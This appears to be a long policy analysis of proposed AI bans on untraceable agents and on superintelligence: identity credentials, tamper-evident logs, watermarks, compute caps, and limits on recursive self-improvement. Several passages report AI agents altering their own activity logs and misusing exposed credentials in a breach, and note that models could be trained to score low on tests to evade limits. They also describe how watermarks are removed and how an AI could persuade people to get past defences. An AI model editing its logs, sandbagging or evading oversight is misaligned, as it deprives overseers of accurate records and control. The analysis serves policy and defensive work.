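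## Banning AI systems that cannot be traced

A liability rule helps victims only if they can find out whose AI system harmed them. Suppose an AI agent tricks a shop's ordering software into sending €40,000 worth of laptops to an empty house. The shop's owner can't sue until she knows who was running the agent, and a court would then want to see what the agent had done. A law could ban AI systems whose operators or actions can't be identified. But policy documents use "traceable" in several senses, and the scope of a ban would depend on which one lawmakers meant.

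### Identity, records and provenance

Traceability of *identity* means people can establish who operates an agent and for whom it acts. Traceability of *records* means they can reconstruct what the agent did and, as far as possible, why. Traceability of *provenance* means they can establish where something came from, such as which system produced a picture or which earlier model someone adapted to make a new one.

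A system can be traceable in one sense and not in another. The laptop thief might keep a complete log on his own computer, but that wouldn't help the shop find him. A bank may know which customer an agent works for and still be unable to find out why it sold her shares.

| Meaning | An AI system is untraceable if | Does this depend on the system or its deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It acts without credentials, or with somebody else's | Almost entirely on deployment |
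| Records | Nobody logged its actions, or someone could have altered the log | On both |
| Provenance | Its output or its weights carry no reliable mark of origin | On both, because developers add marks and users can remove them |

A model that is easy to trace when it runs under a company's account becomes hard to trace when it uses a stolen password. If lawmakers are concerned with tracing identity, a ban on building "untraceable models" makes little sense, because an inspector could not tell whether a model is untraceable by examining it.

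An operator can only keep logs that the software can produce, so record-keeping depends partly on the product. The reasons for an action are harder to record than the action itself. For example, a log can show that an AI agent read a news article just before selling shares, but not that it sold them because of the article.

### Duties to keep systems traceable, but no proposed ban

No international body appears to have proposed an outright ban on untraceable AI systems. There are duties and recommendations to keep systems traceable, but most of them are voluntary.

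The closest example to a ban on untraceable AI among the red lines on the Global Call's website is a ban on AI posing as a human. An agent could comply by announcing that it is an AI, without revealing who runs it. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to leaders, calls for a legal ban on building uncontrollable systems. That would not necessarily cover untraceable ones, because people may be able to stop an agent immediately without knowing whose it is.

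UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council in November that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", Xinhua reported. Holding anyone to account requires records, but a call for accountability is much weaker than a call to ban every system that lacks them.

In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, according to The News International's *UN agency launches group to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). The group aims to keep agents identifiable and under human control, according to Constantin's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). ITU focus groups do preparatory work for standards, which companies may ignore unless a government writes them into law.

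The most detailed international text is a report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including traceable identity and auditability. It was published in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) as a companion to a research agenda that had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese AI companies. The contributors describe the Consensus as scientific and "not a policy document", so it proposes no ban either.

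### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify new risks, monitor the systems after they are sold and oversee their operation. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

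A provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails these requirements, so Article 12 already works as a narrow ban on products that keep no records. The ban is also fairly easy to apply. For example, an inspector can submit ten invented applications to a system that screens job applicants and check whether the log contains all ten.

The minimum storage period may be too short for some harms. If an employer rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the pattern might become visible only after a year of hiring, by which time the employer could lawfully have deleted half the evidence. A longer period would help those applicants, but it would also leave more personal data for hackers to steal.

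Article 12 doesn't cover most general-purpose agents, such as one that orders laptops. Guidance elsewhere is broader. The OECD's AI principles call for records that let people investigate a system's results, and a Chinese standards committee wants operators of large models to log the activities of both the system and its users. Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They may be right about the direction, but neither the OECD principles nor the Chinese committee's framework is binding.

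### Credentials for agents

Most websites are built as if a person were behind every action. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a report by the American think tank IST, describes a workshop on this subject. Participants disagreed about how quickly AI agents were changing the internet, but agreed that people have very little ability to tell who is acting online, and for whom.

Many users make the problem worse by giving an agent their own password, because the website then sees only the user. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, wants agents to act openly "on behalf of" a person instead. Suppose a woman wants an agent to renew her car insurance:

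1. She logs in to an identity provider and approves a limited permission. The agent may spend up to €600 on car insurance, until Friday.
2. The provider gives the agent a credential that contains the agent's own identifier, a code for the customer and these limits. It signs the credential with a secret key.
3. The agent presents the credential to the insurer, whose computer checks the signature against the provider's published key. If anyone has changed €600 to €6,000, the check fails.
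4. The insurer stores the identifiers with the sale. If the agent buys the wrong policy, the insurer can find both the customer and the company that supplied the agent.

According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have shown that this can work within existing website login systems. Parts of it are already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can distinguish it from impostors. The signature alone shows which company's product made the request, but not which customer the agent is acting for.

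A credential is also only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it. Participants in a discussion reported in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* made this point about linking agents to the people they represent. If a careless issuer accepts any name and email address, the laptop thief can get a valid credential in an invented name.

#### Registers and draft laws

In 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published an implementation guide that calls for a central registration platform for agents. The platform would list each agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. Chinese standards officials are also developing identity codes for agents.

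In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has circulated a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, which would require every agent to be linked to the identity of its human operator. According to 商傳媒 SUN MEDIA's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would set identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet suppliers. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved supplier. Unlike China's planned register, which mainly covers who made an agent, Warner's draft concerns who is using it. Victims usually need the user's identity more than the maker's, but it is also much more sensitive.

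Singapore relies on advice from IMDA, its technology and media regulator, which suggests that organisations make AI agents' actions traceable through identity management and access controls. IMDA revised this guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and added material on agent identity, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

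All of these schemes have the same weakness. A signature is very hard to forge but easy to leave off, so it protects a website only if the website turns away agents without one. But such an agent can use an ordinary browser and pass for a human visitor. The website could ask every visitor without a signature for identification, but then people would have to identify themselves too.

### Labels and watermarks

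Rules on provenance mostly concern AI output. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. China's labelling rules, which have applied since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and a hidden label with the provider's name or code in the file's metadata (the information stored alongside the content). Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep logs about that user for at least six months.

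A European mark only has to show that an AI made the content, while the Chinese hidden label also identifies the company. Neither has to name the user. Someone investigating a fake video of a politician would still need the company's account records to find out who made it, and there would be no such records if whoever made it had used a downloaded model.

#### How easily people can remove them

A screenshot is enough to get rid of metadata, because it copies the picture and nothing else. A watermark is more durable because it is part of the content. In a simple watermark for text, a secret rule divides all words into two equal halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly prefers green ones. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about half of each. If *n* is the number of words and *g* the number of green ones, a detector calculates how unusual the text is:

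*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

For a text of 200 words with 140 green ones, *z* is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million human texts would score as high by chance. If another program, which also doesn't know the rule, then replaces 140 of the 200 words, the 60 that remain include about 42 green ones and the 140 new words include about 70. The total falls to about 112, and *z* to 1.7. About one human text in 20 scores that high, so a university that treated this score as proof would wrongly accuse about 500 of every 10,000 students who had written their own essays.

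Determined attackers can also make image watermarks harder to detect. In 2025 the computer scientists Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, an attack that works without knowledge of the watermark. It cut the best detection rate to 43% even among watermarks that alter an image's structure, which are harder to remove.

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about identifying AI-generated sexual images of children and fake nudes. They consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting everyone to adopt watermarks, detectors and metadata standards. This is compatible with UnMarker's results if most people who make such images never try to remove a mark. Labelling duties are worthwhile for that reason. A ban on all unmarked output would add little, because the people it was meant to stop would remove the marks, and a platform can't tell an AI picture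 from a photograph just by finding no mark.

### Where a general ban would fail

#### A downloaded model on a private computer

A doctor summarises her patients' notes with an open-weight model on a laptop that has no internet connection. The model has no registered identity, keeps no log and adds no watermark, so it is untraceable in every sense. She chose it partly because she doesn't want a record of her patients' illnesses on anyone else's servers. A ban on untraceable systems would make her an offender, and the police could enforce it only by searching private computers.

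The laptop thief may use the same model, and it could be a capable one, since Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are only three to 12 months behind the frontier. But the thief's agent acts on somebody else's system, so lawmakers could require identification when an agent places an order or logs in to an outside service. The thief would disobey, though the shop could still refuse to send €40,000 of goods to a buyer without a credential.

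#### An agent that hires other agents

If an AI agent organising a conference delegates work to three helper agents, each of them delegates to three more, and this continues for five rounds, there will be 363 helpers, some of which may exist for only a few seconds. Giving each a permanent identity is impractical, so designers use credentials that expire with the task. Each helper's credential should also refer to the credential of the agent that delegated to it and grant no more authority, so that an agent allowed to spend €800 can't authorise a helper to spend €8,000.

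The more hand-overs there are between AI agents, the more likely it is that a record is missing. If each hand-over has a 99% chance of leaving a proper record, a chain of five will have complete records about 95% of the time, and a chain of 20 about 82%. When the agents belong to different companies, the missing record may also be in another country. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of keeping the records coherent to whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents. That works if one company runs the coordination, but not if agents find each other on an open market and nobody coordinates them.

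Stolen credentials are worse than missing ones because they lead investigators to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, so a record of those logins would have pointed to the users. Google's cloud service reduces this danger by tying a credential to the environment where the agent is supposed to run, so a copy won't work elsewhere.

#### A log that the agent can edit

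OpenAI's agents altered some activity logs during the 2026 breach, which shows why keeping a log is not enough. One remedy is to give every entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If an agent changes entry 50, that entry's code and all the later ones change too. However, an agent that can edit the whole file can also recalculate every code within seconds. The operator therefore needs to send the latest code to an outsider often, say once a minute, so that a rewritten log no longer matches the codes the outsider holds.

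Even this can't reveal an action that never entered the log, so actions should be recorded somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as the gateway that carries all its network traffic. Google also warns that logs can attract attackers because they may contain users' private information, so an operator has to protect them from people as well as from agents.

Lawmakers could turn this into a fairly precise rule that no company may run an agent on other people's systems if the agent can change or switch off its own log. Of the possible bans on untraceable systems, this one does best on the four tests for a usable red line. An inspector can check compliance by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to delete an entry, and a developer can do the same before release. The rule also would not cover the doctor's laptop or ordinary software that isn't an agent. Companies could still evade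 it by logging too little, so the law would have to list what a log must contain.

### People with good reasons to stay anonymous

Requiring every AI agent to carry its operator's identity could expose whistleblowers and dissidents. An engineer who finds that her employer has hidden a dangerous fault might ask an agent to prepare the evidence for a newspaper and rewrite her letter so that nobody recognises her style. Under such a rule, the journalist's computer would still receive her name with the files, and her employer might obtain it through a court or a hacker. A dissident in a dictatorship would risk prison. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and a universal identity rule would make that promise harder to keep.

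South Korea tried something similar with people in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year. A register of everyone who uses an AI agent would be at least as attractive to thieves, because it could reveal what people had asked their agents to do.

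#### Identity in escrow

Supporters of traceability can reply that an agent needn't show its operator's name to everyone. It could carry a code, while a trusted organisation keeps the name in escrow and releases it only if a court orders it to. Two organisations could also share the secret so that neither can reveal it alone. If the engineer's number in a register is 4,821, one organisation could hold a random number, 7,300, and the other could hold 7,521. Adding them gives 14,821, and dropping the first digit gives 4,821. Neither organisation can learn anything about the engineer's number from its own number alone.

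Escrow would protect her from her employer and from a hacker who broke into only one of the organisations, but it would not protect a dissident whose government controls both organisations and the courts. It also does not settle how to respond when a foreign court asks for a name. A democracy that complied with every such request could identify another country's exiles.

#### Identification only for high-risk actions

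A better reply to the objection is to require identification only for a short list of actions, such as moving more than €10,000, running code on someone else's computer or ordering synthetic DNA. The engineer's agent does none of these when it edits a letter. The laptop thief's agent might also avoid the requirement by splitting the purchase into 50 orders of €800. Sellers would therefore have to add up orders to the same address, much as banks add up transfers to detect money laundering.

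Escrow could then protect the smaller group of people who must identify themselves. A repressive government could still add "publishing political material" to its own list of activities that require identification, and no credential design can prevent that. Countries that negotiate a common standard for agent identity can at least keep publishing and private research off the shared list, so that a company can refuse to identify a dissident and still comply with the standard.

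## Banning superintelligent AI

Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI want governments to prohibit companies from building it at all. They fear that such a system could outwit anyone who tried to stop it, and that no court or regulator could repair the harm afterwards. Knowing who operated the system would not help in that case, because people could no longer act on the information.

### The statement of October 2025

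On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want governments to keep the prohibition until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it [development] will be done safely and controllably". Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the statement's short introduction, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

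AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories to the call for a ban, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. People with little else in common could sign partly because the text is short and does not mention treaties, inspectors or computer chips.

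One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stresses that this is a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one an open letter requested in 2023. The proposed ban has no end date, and a government could keep it even after meeting the two minimum conditions for lifting it.

Both conditions would be hard to apply. If 850 out of 1,000 AI researchers thought a company could build superintelligence safely, some people would call that a consensus. Others would want to know whether the remaining 150 expected a minor accident or human extinction. Governments would also have to decide whose opinion counts, since the researchers who know the systems best often work for the companies that want to build them.

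To measure public support, the institute surveyed 2,000 American adults (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Mowshowitz reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The poll did not cover people outside the United States, who make up 96% of the world's population and would also be affected by superintelligence.

### A draft treaty with a cap on training

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published the text of a possible treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the amount of computation in each training run:

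| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports the run in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it; developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology. It would check compliance with the limits mainly by tracking AI chips.

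The cap is strict, at a tenth of the computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally use that much computation to train a model again. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation.

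Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a cap last. States would have to ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

The ban might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people want), strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions are more specific and harder to meet than those in the October statement.

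### A treaty that pauses only the dangerous models

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaties that other researchers had proposed since 2023. Most of these treaties would regulate models above a threshold of training compute, but the proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest, which suggests that researchers know little about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

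Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead of a general ban. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it several times during development. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Developers could proceed with a large model that passed, whereas the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would normally ban it for its size alone.

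This treaty would block fewer useful models, but it depends heavily on the tests. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Tests can also exaggerate a danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

The proposal is also unclear about doubtful cases. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must order a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With current tests, an institute might often be unable to reach either conclusion. The negotiators would have to specify in the text who has the burden of proof, because that would determine whether the developer could continue.

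### Defining superintelligence by ability

A ban could use the definition in the October statement and forbid AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An inspector would then need a list of tasks and a rule for how many of them a system must outperform all humans on before the ban applies.

Even the best current models answer some easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in 85.8% of the groups.

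If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain groups. Most of the mistakes concern pictures. A company could therefore point to a stable weakness to argue that its model isn't superintelligent, and the law would permit the model even if it were dangerous because it surpassed every human at hacking, persuasion and biology.

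The exam doesn't show that people are generally better at these questions. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But outperforming "all humans" is a demanding standard, and a careful person with good eyesight can count mugs correctly every time.

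Lawmakers could lower the standard to "many cognitive tasks", but pocket calculators already outperform everyone at arithmetic, and chess programs outperform everyone at chess. Any test of ability also has to wait until a developer has trained at least part of the model.

Scher and colleagues base their legal definition of superintelligence on a different ability, that of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This describes exactly what they fear, but no inspector could safely test for it. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the compute cap determines what is banned.

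### Defining it by a benchmark

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, would give inspectors a number, but it is hard to choose one that will stay meaningful for longer than a treaty takes to negotiate. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

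If governments had agreed in July 2025 to ban any model that scored above 50%, the limit would have looked generous, at ten times the best score at the time. Fourteen months later they would have had to ban a commercial product or raise the limit. Raising it would not have helped for long, because a test on which the best model scores 97.6% can't distinguish that model from a far more capable one.

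Companies normally want the highest possible score on the test, but a legal limit would also make them want a low one, and it is easy to train a model to get mathematics questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them. If a ban relied on a private test, a company could not check beforehand whether its model was legal.

### Defining it by training compute

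Developers can count training compute in advance, but it is only an indirect guide to ability.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues for three years, developers will need 27 times less computation. An unchanged cap of 10^24 operations would then allow a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 operations when the treaty began, which is more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

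The result depends strongly on the rate. Each entry below is the amount of training that a capped model would match, measured by the methods of the treaty's first day:

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

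The tripling estimate dates from 2024 and is an average. A single invention can bring several years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by the same researchers' estimate, which equals roughly two years of average progress.

Governments could lower the cap as AI methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, they would have to reduce the cap from 10^24 operations to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. The lower cap would be hard to enforce because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (a common AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only 27 days to perform 3.7 × 10^22. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as computation, because if better methods keep spreading, a cap will eventually have to cover computers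 that ordinary people own.

The draft's procedure for lowering the cap is weak. The head of the technical body can change the cap at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China must both agree, so either could let the limit become looser by refusing to vote. It would be safer for the cap to fall by two-thirds every year unless both countries decided otherwise.

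#### Pretraining loss as another measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure that takes efficiency into account (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers measure after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

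Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He doesn't propose a ban, but lawmakers could use the same loss limits in one. If a developer invented a method that reached a limit with less computation, the limit would still apply and lawmakers wouldn't need to revise the law. Engineers can also track the loss during training and stop when it gets close to the limit.

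Data that OpenAI published with the proposal suggest that a fixed compute cap could now go out of date faster than the tripling estimate implies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Loss falls when developers use more computation or use it more efficiently, so the curve does not give a new rate for efficiency alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who thinks that efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

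A less dramatic explanation for the steep part of the curve is that OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may have fixed that problem and applied two years of ordinary research at the same time. If so, the curve should flatten. A few months of data can't show which explanation is right, so a treaty would have to work in either case.

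Loss also has a serious weakness as a measure, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the equivalent curve for the company. Two models could finish pretraining with the same loss, and one could then be trained for months on cyberattacks. A company could also evade a limit by leaving computer code out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so other companies would first need a shared test set that nobody could train on.

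A sensible ban would probably combine a compute cap that counts both stages of training, a loss limit to catch gains in efficiency, and tests of particular dangerous abilities. Even then, nobody knows which threshold values correspond to superintelligence, so governments would be choosing a safety margin.

### Limiting recursive self-improvement instead

Some campaigners would ban recursive self-improvement, the most likely route to superintelligence, without defining superintelligence itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster.

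A hypothetical example shows why this worries people. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation shortens the next one's development by 20%. The second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.84. Five generations take about 20 months, compared with 30 at a steady pace, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into 30 months (6 ÷ 0.2). In practice, training time would limit the pace. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw, so ten generations that each needed such a run would take at least two and a half years, which is slower than the formula implies but still very fast for a legislature to keep up with.

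On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, three organisations published a short appeal, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. The statement objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It calls on governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify, but does not propose a value for it.

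Staff of the Future of Life Institute, which signed the appeal, asked for two different things within a week. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) demanded "a halt" to the development of such capabilities. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) asked countries to press companies to "limit" their use until research has made it safe, and cited Türk, the UN human rights chief, as wanting the same. Governments would have to define where self-improvement begins if they imposed a halt, or how much is too much if they imposed a limit.

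Companies would already be breaking any rule that forbade AI from taking part in AI research. Stuff reports that Claude generated 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, although the company said of self-improvement that "we are not there yet". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A 25% limit set in February would have seemed remote, but Anthropic would have exceeded it by August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the signatories object to this kind of self-assessment.

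The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that AI self-improvement will come through many small gains in models, tools and how they are connected. It finds no consensus on which signals should trigger a pause. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and describes researchers at the leading companies as more worried about automating their own work than about automating any other job. Their employers are nevertheless trying to automate AI research.

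Human approval might be a better threshold than a percentage. Kaplan wants to avoid self-improvement "without human oversight", which suggests he would accept AI doing the work if people stay in charge. But oversight can become a formality, and a rule that required only a signature would not slow the work down. If AI proposes 1,000 changes to the training software each week and one engineer reviews them in a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each.

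A workable rule could cover large training runs, which are expensive, take months and need thousands of chips. Before each run, the developer would have to tell a regulator how AI contributed to the design and show that people understood the changes. Inspectors could apply this rule today. It would not cover improvements that need no large run, such as better tools for an existing model, so it would slow recursive self-improvement without preventing it.

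### The case for prohibition

The argument for banning superintelligence has four premises:

1. Developers may be able to build it soon.
2. If they build it with anything like today's methods, it could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
3. Waiting would cost less than the risk it removes.
4. Governments can describe and run a ban without creating a worse danger.

#### Is superintelligence near?

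The evidence for the first premise has become much stronger since the October statement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. Pretraining loss has fallen faster since then, and AI now does a substantial part of AI research.

A treaty takes years to negotiate, so governments would have to start well before the danger was certain. It is therefore little reassurance to them that the loss curve may flatten, or that models that still miscount objects such as mugs are some way from surpassing everyone at everything, as sceptics can argue. Scher and colleagues add that stopping late is harder, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which requires watching ordinary computing much more closely.

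#### Is it dangerous?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence for the second premise is indirect. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand and can't reliably read them afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, argues that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AIs will almost certainly be able to get past human defences. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he adds that an AI wouldn't have to defeat a security system if it could persuade a person to help.

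Opponents of a ban object that the often-quoted probabilities of disaster are opinions. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure or none. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny. It supports wide uncertainty, which favours caution when the possible harm is extinction.

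Some supporters of a ban don't rely on the premise that a superintelligence would disobey people. Even a perfectly obedient one could help one government defeat all the others, or put most people out of work. It is less obvious, though, that these dangers justify a ban rather than other laws.

#### What would the world lose by waiting?

A ban would also lead to deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. If superintelligence would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, a ban that delayed it by 20 years would lead to 200 million deaths. If building it now would carry a probability *p* of killing all eight billion people, and waiting would remove that risk entirely, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused when *p* is above 2.5% (200 million ÷ 8 billion). If waiting would remove only half of the risk, *p* would have to be above 5%. If waiting would remove the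 whole risk but superintelligence would save 40 million lives a year, the threshold would be 10%.

People who accept the common estimate of 10% can disagree about a ban because they expect different benefits. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, since extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

Supporters reply that much of the benefit would remain, because people could keep using existing models and the draft treaty allows specialised medical AI. This is partly convincing. A program that predicts how proteins fold would be legal, but a general model that could plan experiments across all of medicine probably would not. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty means giving up some benefits.

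The calculation also depends on the world using the time well. If alignment research made no progress during a 20-year ban, people would face the same risk afterward and would have lost the benefits in the meantime. Some researchers think AI could solve alignment quickly, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AIs able to help might not be trustworthy, and that finishing the work would take more capable and more dangerous ones. The research limits they propose create a similar difficulty, because safety researchers need capable models to study. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and these would need to be granted generously.

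#### Can governments run a ban safely?

A ban need not identify superintelligence precisely if it stops developers well short of it. However, a wide margin also forbids many harmless models, as the cap of 10^24 operations would. Critics of a ban usually object that nobody can define superintelligence, and President Trump adds to the confusion by using the label for all AI, as in Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American official who followed that usage would read the October statement as a call to ban all AI.

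The objection about power is harder to answer. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would approve medium-sized training runs, question researchers about their work and veto decisions by the technical body. A government that wanted to silence a critical scientist could accuse her of prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that states could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because, if a company builds an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history.

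That reply is a good argument against the race, but it doesn't show that these particular powers are necessary. The conditional treaty would spread decisions across a network of safety institutes and need fewer controls on researchers. Scholefield and colleagues also reject several other proposals' call for an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most powerful models. Whoever controlled that laboratory could gain the same power that the ban was supposed to keep out of private hands.

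## Verifying and enforcing a ban

If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence, each would want proof that the other was complying. A state can get such proof only if a violation leaves traces that outsiders can observe, and violations of some bans leave far more traces than others.

### What an inspector would need to observe

| Ban | What a violation looks like | Where the evidence is |
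|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, through a cap on training compute | Many chips work on one job for days or months | Data centres, power supplies, chip sales |
| Systems that people cannot control | A stop command fails, or the developer has no evidence that it works | The developer's tests and logs |
| Self-replication | A weights file moves to an unauthorised computer | Network records and the receiving computer |
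| Untraceable agents | An agent acts without a credential or edits its own log | The services it uses and the operator's systems |
| A forbidden use, such as social scoring | People receive unjustified treatment | The people affected, contracts |

A foreign state might notice a breach of the compute cap without being invited to inspect, because the chips, buildings and electricity used for large-scale computing are hard to hide. To detect breaches of most of the other bans, it would need access to private logs or would have to trust the other country's regulator. Research on verification between states therefore concentrates on large-scale computing.

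*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors first verify the declared uses of AI chips, by checking that a model came from the training run its developer describes and has the properties the developer claims. They then verify that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper considers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

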